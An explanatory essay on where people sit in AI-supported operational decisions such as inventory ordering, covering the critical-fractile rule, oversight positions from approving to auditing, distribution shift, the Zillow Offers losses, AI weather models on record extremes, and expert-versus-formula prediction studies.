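# Human roles in AI-supported operational decisions under uncertainty

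## Operational decisions and the places people can hold in them

An operational decision is one that people make often in running an existing service or supply chain, such as how many units to order this week, whom to put on Saturday's late shift, or which road a van should take. Choosing where to build a warehouse is not an operational decision, because a firm does that rarely and each case differs from the last. Firms make operational decisions daily or weekly, often by the thousand, and most matter little individually. In *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by 42 researchers and practitioners, Cohen, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how firms have moved from experience and intuition towards data and calculation in making these decisions over the last few decades.

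A person usually remains somewhere in the process. We call that person the planner, whatever their job title (buyer, store manager, dispatcher, caseworker). The planner may do as much as enter every quantity or as little as read a report months later.

### From data to action

For example, a shop orders one product once a week. A model uses past sales, current stock, incoming deliveries and the calendar to forecast next week's demand. The forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, so demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 80 and 120. A second calculation turns the forecast into a recommendation, the action the system proposes before any person changes it. The planner can accept the recommendation or override it. An override is any human change to the recommendation, from a difference of three units to a completely different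 order. The order then goes to the supplier, and the shop learns the outcome after a week of sales.

A forecast of 100 does not imply an order of 100. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 4 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 1. Now raise the order one unit at a time. The extra unit saves 4 if demand turns out to be higher than the order and wastes 1 if it does not, so the shop should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

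4 × P(demand above the order) = 1 × P(demand at or below the order)

The balance falls where the probability of meeting demand is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This target probability, set by the costs of ordering too little and too much, is called the critical fractile. On a bell curve, the 80 per cent point lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who must buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

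An order of 117 leaves on average about 19 units unsold, at a cost of 19, and falls a little over 2 units short, at a cost of 9, for a total of 28 a week. Ordering the forecast amount, 100, would leave on average 8 units unsold and fall 8 units short, at a cost of about 40 a week. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the saving of 12 comes entirely from the ordering rule.

Costs rise slowly near the best order and quickly further away. Cohen and colleagues observe that when goods ship in cases of 24, it hardly matters whether a forecast is 63.5 or 65.3. If the shop's supplier also ships in 24s, the choice is between five cases (120 units, expected cost about 28) and four (96 units, about 47). A planner who rounds 117 up to 120 barely changes the expected cost, but rounding down to 96 raises it by about two-thirds.

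Most real shops can sell this week's leftovers next week, and most suppliers take time to deliver. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, by Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), simulates both conditions. In each period the decision maker looks at the stock, the history and any written context, places an order, receives whatever earlier orders have arrived, meets as much demand as the stock allows, and carries the remainder forward. An order may take several periods to arrive or never arrive. The critical fractile has the same form as before, profit per unit divided by the sum of profit and holding cost, and they test values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95.

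Public services go through the same steps, though it is harder to put a monetary value on their errors. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) covers courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. It separates prediction, decision support, final decision and outcome because a failure at any later step can stop a good prediction from having an effect. One of its cases is a large pilot, reported by Behncke and colleagues in 2009, that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so even accurate ones had little chance of helping jobseekers.

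### What the model can measure and what it cannot

A week of 85 sales and a week of 112 both fit the shop's forecast. This variation around a known mean is measurable uncertainty. The model gives each outcome a probability, the ordering rule allows for the variation, and the shop can budget 28 a week for what remains. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) called this kind of uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for cases that nobody can measure. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* reproduces the passage in which he argues that a measurable uncertainty is in effect no uncertainty at all. Everyday usage does not make this distinction, so "measurable" and "unmeasurable" are the safer words.

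The shop cannot measure its uncertainty about whether mean demand is still 100. Suppose a competitor across the road closed on Friday and demand now averages 130. The sales history does not reflect this change, so the system still recommends 117 and reports an 80 per cent chance of meeting demand. The real chance is about 26 per cent, and the expected cost has risen from 28 to roughly 68.

The boundary between the two kinds is less sharp than Knight's terms suggest. With only five past weeks of data, the shop's estimate of the mean has a standard error of about 20/√5, or 9 units. A careful model can include that error, which raises the combined standard deviation to about 22 and the best order to 118. A firm that has watched many competitors close could also estimate how a closure affects sales. But all such calculations assume that next week comes from the same process as the recorded weeks.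 Later data can reveal that this assumption has failed, usually after the shop has placed some bad orders, and statistical models break down in several ways when it fails.

Not every suspected shift is worth acting on. If the planner orders for a mean of 130 (147 units) and the mean is still 100, the expected cost is about 47. That is less than the 68 for missing a real change, because leftovers are cheap here relative to shortages. If these are the only two possible means and orders, the larger order has the lower expected cost once the planner puts the chance of a real shift above about one in three. With a product that spoils overnight and earns a thin margin, the planner would need to be much surer of a shift before ordering more.

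### Three kinds of system

A statistical forecasting model uses past data to make a prediction, such as "mean 100, standard deviation 20". The model may be a simple average or, as Cohen and colleagues describe, a machine-learning model that draws on hundreds of variables such as promotions, weather and customer profiles. A person or another system must then turn that prediction into an action.

An optimisation method takes a forecast, a set of costs and a set of constraints, and computes the action that scores best. The critical-fractile rule is a very small example. A staff scheduler is a large one, with constraints on who can work when and what labour law permits. The ordering formula in Baek and colleagues' simulation is between the two in size. It estimates the mean and spread of demand from the whole history, then uses these, the promised delivery time and the critical fractile to set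 a stock target. It subtracts what is already in transit and caps the result to prevent wild swings in orders. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a rule for acting by trial and error, usually in simulation, also belongs here if one sorts systems by what they produce, although Cohen and colleagues treat it as a separate family.

Forecasting and optimisation usually run in sequence, but a more accurate forecast does not always lead to a proportionally better decision, because a small error can make the optimiser produce a quite different plan. Some researchers therefore train the forecasting model directly on the cost of the resulting decisions.

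The newest kind is the language-model agent, a system that plans steps, uses tools and can take actions. It is built on a large language model, which generates and transforms text. Baek and colleagues tested such an agent in early 2026, running it on Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5 Mini. Each period, the agent received a written message with the stock position, the demand history, a product description or date, and the formula's recommendation. It returned an order quantity with reasons, and could leave a note for later periods, such as that deliveries were taking three periods instead of the promised one. Its instructions listed the formula's assumptions (steady demand, delivery on time, no lost orders) so that it could depart from the formula when they failed. Unlike the formula, such an agent can use information like "the shop across the road has closed", provided that somebody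 supplies it.

None of this determines what role the planner should have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from capability. They can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a crude one run unattended on a narrow task. The same distinction applies to older tools, such as a reorder formula from the 1980s.

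### Six positions

Scales of human and machine control are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For operational decisions, six positions cover most arrangements. They differ in what the planner sees, how much time there is, and what the planner can still change.

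| Position | What the planner sees | Time available | What the planner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | The recommendation, stock and recent demand, sometimes written reasons | Until the order deadline, shared among all items | The whole action; no order goes out until the planner enters one |
| Approving each recommendation | One proposed action and a short summary | Often seconds per item | Accept or refuse, sometimes amend |
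| Reviewing by exception | Only the cases the system sends, with the reason for sending them | More per case, counted from the alert | Those cases; the other orders have already gone |
| Giving periodic guidance | Results since the last checkpoint | A scheduled pause | The direction of coming orders |
| Setting goals and limits | Total cost, service levels, budgets | Days or weeks | Cost figures, targets, caps, alert rules |
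| Auditing afterwards | Records of actions and their outcomes | No order deadline | Future rules, or whether the system stays in use |

Deciding with advice differs from approving each recommendation in who produces the final number, though the two look alike on an organisation chart. Baek and colleagues tried three arrangements on 69 participants in a classroom. In two of them, the participant typed in the order. One showed the formula's recommendation alone, and the other added the agent's recommendation and its reasons. An approver starts from a finished order and needs only to click. A planner who must approve 400 items in the two hours before the supplier's deadline has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to notice an order of 1,170 that should be 117 but not enough to find out about the shop across the road.

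In review by exception, the system acts alone except in cases sent to a person. This gives the planner that time back but makes the planner depend on whoever wrote the rule for sending cases. Suppose the rule flags any order more than 30 per cent away from the usual one. If the mean moves to 130 and the system still recommends 117, the order looks normal and the rule does not flag it. A rule that compares recent sales with the forecast would do better, but only after the sales have come in. Feng and colleagues call the person in this role an "approver", since their agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or when an action needs consent. They list how an agent can reliably recognise such actions as an open question.

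With periodic guidance, the system places every order and the planner advises it at intervals. In the third classroom arrangement, the agent ordered on its own, and every four periods the participant could write free-text advice for it to use from then on. If news breaks just after one of these checkpoints, up to four orders go out before the participant can tell the agent about it. If the news is a jump in mean demand from 100 to 130, each of those orders costs about 40 more than it should. Feng and colleagues call this user a "consultant", someone who can comment and ask for changes but may have no means of taking over. The label can be confusing because an earlier scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, uses "consultant" for the AI.

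People who set goals and limits are the furthest from any single order, but their choices affect every order. If a manager decides that an unhappy customer costs 9 instead of 4, the critical fractile becomes 0.9 and the weekly order rises from 117 to about 126 without anyone changing individual recommendations. A badly chosen goal also affects every order. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* describes fast fashion, where responding faster to demand can leave fewer unsold garments in shops but more wasted fabric and half-finished stock at suppliers. A firm that counts only unsold garments would record this as an improvement.

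The auditor knows the actual demand, which nobody knew when the order was placed, but this is of limited help in judging any one order. A correct order of 117 falls short one week in five, so demand of 128 in a single week doesn't show that the order was a mistake. It takes results from several weeks to tell bad luck from a wrong estimate of mean demand, and an auditor who judges planners or systems on single outcomes will penalize good decisions. Feng and colleagues' "observer" has a similar role, but watches the activity log while the agent works and has only one control, an emergency off-switch.

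A firm can fill several of these positions at once. For example, a manager might set the cost figures in January, a planner might clear the flagged orders each morning, and someone in finance might check a sample of the records every quarter. The arrangement can also differ by product. The same planner might use the AI's advice to decide orders for winter coats, while orders for socks are placed without the planner seeing them.

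## Where statistical models break down

A demand model summarises how customers, suppliers and the firm behaved while its training data was being collected. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced this data and those in which the firm uses the model, for example because a competitor has closed.

Some notation helps to separate the kinds of shift. Let x stand for what the model receives (price, date, weather, recent sales) and y for the outcome, here weekly demand. The training data come from a joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

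P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A forecasting model estimates P(y | x), the demand that follows from a given combination of inputs. P(x) is how often each combination occurs. When only P(x) changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. When P(y | x) changes, they call it concept shift, or concept drift if the change is gradual.

### Inputs, relations, missing variables and distorted records

Covariate shift does little harm while the new inputs stay within the range of the training data. A shop that starts discounting more often still has plenty of past discount weeks to learn from, but its forecasts become less reliable when it tries a deeper discount than any before.

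A regression tree cannot predict demand outside the range of its training data. It sorts past weeks into groups by simple tests (is the discount above 15 per cent? is it December?) and predicts the average demand of the group into which the new week falls. If weekly demand in the training data ran from 80 to 140, every prediction lies between 80 and 140. A random forest averages many trees, so it has the same limit. Suppose the shop holds a 60 per cent clearance sale and 300 people want the product. The tree predicts at most 140, the ordering rule adds its usual margin of 17, and the shop falls at least 143 units short. At 4 per unit, the shortage costs at least 572, about twenty times the expected cost of an ordinary week.

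A straight-line model has no upper limit on its predictions. If demand rose by 2 units for every point of discount, from 100 at full price to 140 at 20 per cent off, the line gives 220 at 60 per cent off. But the data can't show whether the true figure is 150 or 300. The model avoids a fixed limit only by assuming that demand keeps rising at the same rate.

Concept shift can occur even when the inputs are ordinary. Suppose a 20 per cent discount has always lifted demand to 140, but a rival begins matching every discount and the same offer now lifts it only to 110. The system orders 157, and the expected cost is about 47 instead of 28. Because the price and date look like those of many past weeks, a check for unusual inputs alone would pass this order.

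A missing variable can lie harmlessly outside a model for years. Take a café next to a concert hall that was closed for repairs throughout the training period. The staff scheduler expects 60 customers every Saturday evening and is about right. Then the hall reopens with concerts on half of all Saturdays, and the café gets 120 customers on those evenings and 60 on the others. Writing z for whether there is a concert:

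P(y | x) = P(y | x, concert) × P(concert | x) + P(y | x, no concert) × P(no concert | x)

Customers may behave the same on concert nights as before, but the share of Saturdays with concerts has changed. In a model without z, this appears as a change in P(y | x). Retraining on a few months of new data would have been enough for the rival's discounts, but it doesn't help much here. A model refitted to the new Saturdays without the concert calendar predicts 90 every week and is wrong by 30 each time.

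The firm's own decisions can also distort the records. Most shops record only what they sold, so they miss customers who find an empty shelf. If the shop stocks 117 units and 140 people want one, the record shows 117. If weekly demand has a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, sales recorded over many weeks at that stock level have a mean just under 98 and a standard deviation just under 17. A model refitted to these records recommends 112 units. The shop then runs out more often, and refitting the model to the records made since then lowers the recommendation to just under 110. The system still reports an 80 per cent chance of meeting demand, but the real chance is now 68 per cent, even though demand hasn't changed. The firm can correct this by recording when the shelf emptied and treating that week's demand as "at least 117", which requires data on stock as well as on sales.

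### Why the stated confidence stays high

Many systems report a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome in a stated share of cases. For the shop, the 90 per cent interval is 100 ± 1.645 × 20, or 67 to 133. If mean demand rises to 130, only about 56 per cent of outcomes fall within that range. If it rises to 140, two standard deviations above the original mean, about 36 per cent do. In both cases the system still reports 67 to 133 as the 90 per cent interval.

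The width of a forecast interval usually comes from the spread of past errors, which are the differences between earlier forecasts and outcomes. A shift in conditions therefore affects the width only after it has produced errors, and then slowly. For example, if a shop estimates the standard deviation of its errors from 52 weeks and one of those weeks has a miss of 60 units, the estimate rises from 20 to about 21.5 units.

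Some methods widen the prediction interval as inputs move away from the training data. This helps with a clearance sale, where the inputs are unfamiliar, but not when a rival starts matching discounts. In that case, familiar inputs lead to different outcomes, and a confidence measure computed from inputs alone cannot detect the change. Another common method runs several models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but models trained on the same history can agree closely and all be wrong.

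### Errors that do not cancel

A manager who looks after 100 products may reasonably expect errors to even out, with some items selling more than forecast and others less. Whether they do depends on correlation. If each item has mean demand of 100 and an error with standard deviation σ = 20, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total error over n items is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

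If the errors are independent, the second term is zero and the standard deviation of the total is √(100 × 400) = 200 units, or 2 per cent of total demand of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is √2,020,000, about 1,420 units, or 14 per cent of total demand.

If items' errors have a correlation of 0.5, each error can be split into two equal parts, one specific to the item and one shared by all items, each with a standard deviation of 14.1. Across 100 items, the specific parts mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 141, while the shared part grows 100-fold to 1,414. Adding more items doesn't help, because the total error would still be about 14 per cent of demand with 1,000 items.

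Correlation between forecast errors matters for any resource that products share, such as warehouse space, vans or staff. Suppose a manager provides room for 10,329 units, which demand would exceed in one week in twenty if the errors were independent. If the correlation is actually 0.5, demand exceeds the space in about 41 per cent of weeks. The manager is more likely to wrongly assume independence when the historical data include few events that push demand for all products in the same direction at once.

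### The pandemic

COVID-19 combined all these failures within a few weeks. In March 2020, households in many countries bought weeks' worth of groceries at once, while offices and restaurants closed. No training set had a column for lockdowns, and adding one would not have helped, because it would have held the same value in every past week.

A hypothetical but typical example shows how shortages distorted sales records for pasta. A grocer normally sells 100 packets a week and stocks 117. In the first week, 300 customers want a packet, but the grocer can sell only 117. In the second, 200 want one, but the supplier delivers nothing and recorded sales are 0. A delivery arrives in the third week, but customers have already stocked up and only 60 packets sell. Over the three weeks, demand averages 187 packets a week, while recorded sales average 59. Someone who saw only the sales figures might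 conclude that demand for pasta was falling.

The pandemic can distort forecasts again a year later, because a model with yearly seasonality uses data from March 2020 to predict March 2021 unless somebody has marked those weeks as abnormal. Forecasts of total demand can also hide errors in individual products. Demand for pasta rose while demand for sandwiches near offices collapsed, so a chain's total forecast could look tolerable even when its vans carried the wrong goods.

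COVID disrupted the housing market well beyond the first weeks. About twenty months into the pandemic, Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". She pointed to prices that vary lot by lot and to purchases that had become more emotional than ever.

### Zillow Offers

She was commenting on the November 2021 closure of Zillow Offers, through which the American property website Zillow bought homes directly from their owners and resold them. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said that this required accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead. It also mentioned a guardrail of plus or minus 2 percentage points on unit economics, roughly the return on each home, which left little margin for error.

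In the third quarter of 2021, the programme bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get back, and it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). The write-down equals about $31,000 per home bought in the third quarter. The company also announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, its chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated.

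Court papers from an investors' lawsuit describe human involvement in Zillow's offers for homes, although the case is often cited as an example of an algorithm that failed without human supervision. According to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts. In February 2021 it introduced a programme in some markets that used the algorithm's estimate as the initial offer, which the investors say took the pricing expert out of that step. By June the company was missing its home-buying targets because the algorithms were "under-modeling" the rise in prices, as Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* recounts from the court documents. The investors allege that Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", under which purchasing managers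 raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent.

The order recites these allegations without finding them true. The Western District of Washington's *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022) quotes Barton attributing better buying to "the machines getting smarter" in May 2020. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* explains that the company's statements about its algorithms became a legal issue because they could mislead investors if people were setting the prices with these additions. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court let the investors continue as a class in September 2025, in a ruling about the effect of the statements on the share price.

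If the allegations are right, the model predicted prices that were too low in the spring, and the firm overpaid after people had corrected for this. Such a correction can easily overshoot. Suppose the model assumes that prices rise 1 per cent a month, they actually rise 2 per cent, and the firm holds a home for four months. Managers see the 4 per cent gap and add it to every offer. If growth then falls to half a per cent a month, the home gains 2 per cent instead of the 8 per cent built into the offer, and the firm has overpaid by 6 per cent. The managers' addition is also a forecast, and it depends on last quarter's conditions as much as the model does.

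A pricing analyst who knows that one house backs on to a railway can add a fact about that house. A blanket increase adds no such information, and it puts the same error into every purchase. Independent errors of 5 per cent on 9,680 homes would average out to about 0.05 per cent across the portfolio, but a shared error of 5 per cent would remain 5 per cent. On a $400,000 home, the largest alleged increase is $28,000, compared with a guardrail of $8,000.

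Another problem is that owners know their homes better than the buyer does. Suppose a firm's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and owners know the true value and accept only offers at or above it. The firm then buys the homes it overvalued, and overpays by about 4 per cent on average. It is hard to say how much this contributed to Zillow's losses, but testing the model on all homes would not have revealed the problem, because the homes the firm bought were not a random sample.

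### Weather models and events without precedent

Weather forecasting allows much cleaner tests of statistical models than the pandemic or the 2021 housing market, which nobody can rerun with a different model. Forecasts can be checked against new outcomes every few hours all over the world. They can also be compared with forecasts from physics-based models, which calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture from equations and do not depend on past examples in the same way. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physical model. Carriers, utilities and emergency services act on both kinds of forecast.

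Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the most direct experiment. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the data for 1979 to 2015, and a second on the same data without any moment when a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) existed anywhere. For a third version, they removed the same number of moments at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether a smaller training set alone would worsen the forecasts. They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

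The two versions that had strong storms in their training data forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, but underestimated their strength. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 here means below 970 hectopascals. The restricted version, whose training data included no pressures below 988, failed to forecast these storms, and its predictions barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in its training data. Similarly, the regression tree cannot predict values above its ceiling of 140.

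Neither average accuracy nor agreement among forecasts revealed this. All three versions were about equally good on ordinary weather and on weak cyclones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, five separately trained copies of the restricted version, each run from 51 slightly different starting points, produced 255 forecasts. All of them showed the storm weakening at first and its central pressure staying above 980 hPa. An official who took this narrow range as a sign of certainty would have prepared for a moderate hurricane.

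Sun and colleagues tested one model and deliberately removed the storms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on naturally occurring records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm. Across all days, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly outperformed HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, but HRES was more accurate on records at almost every forecast length.

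The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its previous extreme. The models also tended to miss the same events, so switching between them or averaging them would give less protection than expected from the number of models.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, a reply by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues published in October 2026, argues that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single number and learn by minimising squared error, which leads them to output the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a four in five chance of 30 degrees and a one in five chance of 40, the mean is 32. On a day that reaches 40, the forecast looks 8 degrees too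 low even though the probabilities were right. HRES calculates one physically possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40. The shop's forecast of 100 would also look too low to someone who examined only the weeks with demand above 140.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They repeated the comparison on cases chosen because both forecasts exceeded the record, rather than because the outcome did, and HRES still performed better. This addresses the selection of cases, but the outputs still represent different things.

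Wessel and colleagues therefore compared forecasts that give a range of outcomes. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's ensemble of 50 physics runs for heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 or 0). On record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble by 24 per cent and WeatherGen by 21 per cent. Depending on forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of all records lay above every physics run, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. The physics ensemble's range was too narrow, as the shop's interval was after the mean moved. A simple statistical correction, which the team fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the ensemble's share of missed records to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40 per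 cent more records than occurred.

These results depend considerably on which dataset is taken as the true temperature. The European Centre's operational analysis shows 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 shows 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. The AI models' advantage became inconsistent when forecasts were compared with ERA5. It returned when they were compared with 5,778 weather stations, though half of the station records were still higher than every AI forecast, and 62 to 63 per cent were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and they say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Their results do show that any such limits do not currently make the best AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too, according to Physics World.

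For cyclones, the accuracy of AI models depends on what is being forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, also called WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based European ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds, which the European ensemble forecast more accurately. A haulier deciding which depot to close mainly needs the location, while a port deciding whether its cranes will stand needs the wind speed. AI track forecasts can also be less accurate when a storm takes an unusual path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse than them on storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

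### How far the range can be extended

Retraining is the simplest remedy, though detecting the shift is a separate task. Cohen and colleagues note that firms can retrain demand models frequently to follow changes in the market. How quickly the model adapts depends on how much history it uses. If the shop estimates its mean from the last 52 weeks and demand jumps from 100 to 130, the estimate is still only about 105 after eight weeks. With an eight-week window, the estimate reaches 130 by then, but in normal times its standard error is about 7 units instead of 3, so orders vary more even when average demand hasn't changed. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that follow a machine or process as it runs, lists adaptation from limited incoming data among the open problems.

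Training a model on a wider range of data can help prepare it for a shift in conditions. In the cyclone experiment, versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin still had some skill there, and the version without strong Western Pacific storms matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms in that basin. They had learned from strong tropical cyclones in other basins. Cyclones outside the tropics with equally low pressure were also in the training data but did not help, because different processes drive them.

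In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 for that region in the data used to train AI weather models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, Fuxi, stayed below 33. The training data included similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and the team's tests suggest that the successful models had learned from those, which the team calls translocation. They found no evidence of extrapolation, meaning learning from weaker storms to predict a stronger one. The European Centre's physics model also forecast the event well.

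A retailer facing an unfamiliar disruption can look for records from a place where it began earlier. Italy locked down two weeks before the United Kingdom in March 2020, so a chain with shops in both countries had some relevant records before British shelves emptied. Christmas sales would have been a poor substitute, even if the peak was large, because shoppers plan for Christmas and stop buying for it on a known date.

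Firms and forecasters can also deliberately add rare events to a model's training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on general weather data and a worldwide database of historical cyclones. In its developers' own evaluation on storms from 2023 to 2025, it predicted track, intensity and size a day or more further ahead than leading operational models, with about the same accuracy. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) go beyond the historical record. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it westward, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as synthetic training data, but producing them does not show that training on them improves forecasts of real ones.

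Constraints and structure give the model information that holds outside the data. Even a small change of this kind can raise the highest value a tree can predict. If the shop's tree predicts the ratio of this week's demand to last week's, and past ratios ran up to 1.4, it can predict 308 once last week's demand has reached 220. It still cannot predict the first jump from 100. Cohen and colleagues describe a larger version, which builds known properties of inventory or pricing problems into a fixed structure and uses a neural network to learn the rest.

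Physical laws are the strongest constraints of this sort, and Zhang and colleagues think they are probably why HRES holds up on record-breaking events. They propose hybrids that combine equations with learned parts, but adding a law may not be enough. In the 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues checked whether forecasts kept a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of the storm. Both the restricted FourCastNet and the version trained on everything violated it. The latter still forecast the storms fairly well, so the violation cannot by itself explain the restricted version's failure. A shop also has far fewer laws to use. Its stock at the end of the week always equals opening stock plus deliveries minus sales and losses, but no such equation exists for how much pasta people buy when they are frightened.

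Pretrained time-series models are the most recent attempt to widen the range. Their developers train one large model on many series from different sources, and a firm then applies it to its own data with little or no further training. The training series may include sudden jumps, collapses and slow recoveries even if the shop has never had one. For problems with many decisions and few data, Cohen and colleagues describe a related method that pretrains a model on synthetic data encoding knowledge of operations, then fine-tunes it on a few real observations. The Dubai result suggests that such breadth helps when the training data included something similar, and helps much less when they didn't. A pretrained model may recognise the pattern after one or two weeks of sales at 130. On the Saturday after the competitor closes, though, it has the same sales history as the shop's old model, and that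 history ends before the closure.

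## What planners know that the model does not

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, and the experts have rarely predicted better, even when they knew more. That record is a reason for caution about overruling a formula, even when changing the order seems sensible because a planner has walked past the closed shop that Saturday and knows something missing from the sales history.

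### Experts against formulas

One of the first comparisons of human judgement with mechanical prediction concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each of 3,000 offenders were favourable, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their judgements. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

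In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and habits, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

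The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" means that an expert combines the facts in their head, and "statistical" means that a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well in every study. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies. The rule was clearly better in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a lead about as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. The expert had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. The eight exceptions had no field or type of expert in common, and the experts' experience made little difference.

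*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of this analysis, puts the rule's average advantage at about 10 per cent. It covers health and human behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about orders and shift plans. But the likely explanation for the advantage applies to planners too. As Kuncel (2013) summarises the reviews, people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it into a decision. Unlike a formula, an expert may give the same fact a lot of weight one day and little the next.

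### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. An equation predicts from a professor's age, subject and personality that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg.

This is a good override because the fact is certain, since a doctor has seen the leg, and its effect is obvious without statistics. A broken leg is also so rare that the equation has no term for it, and a few hundred ordinary evenings would not provide enough data to estimate one. The counsellors' interviews had none of these qualities. They produced many impressions, each loosely related to grades, that someone still had to weigh.

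In operations, the equivalent of a broken leg is private information, meaning facts relevant to the decision that the planner has and the model does not. Suppose the shop sells 100 units in an average week, 40 of them to the canteen of a nearby factory. The canteen manager tells the planner that the factory will close on Friday. Mean weekly demand will then fall to 60 units, but the system will still recommend 117.

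The sales history cannot contain the closure, because it hasn't happened yet. Some past events are also missing, because nobody recorded them. A marketing manager may agree by phone to put a product at the end of an aisle and never enter it in the promotions calendar. The model's forecast is then too low for the week of the display, when sales jump to 180, and may be too high for the following week, because the model has no data linking the jump to a display that has ended.

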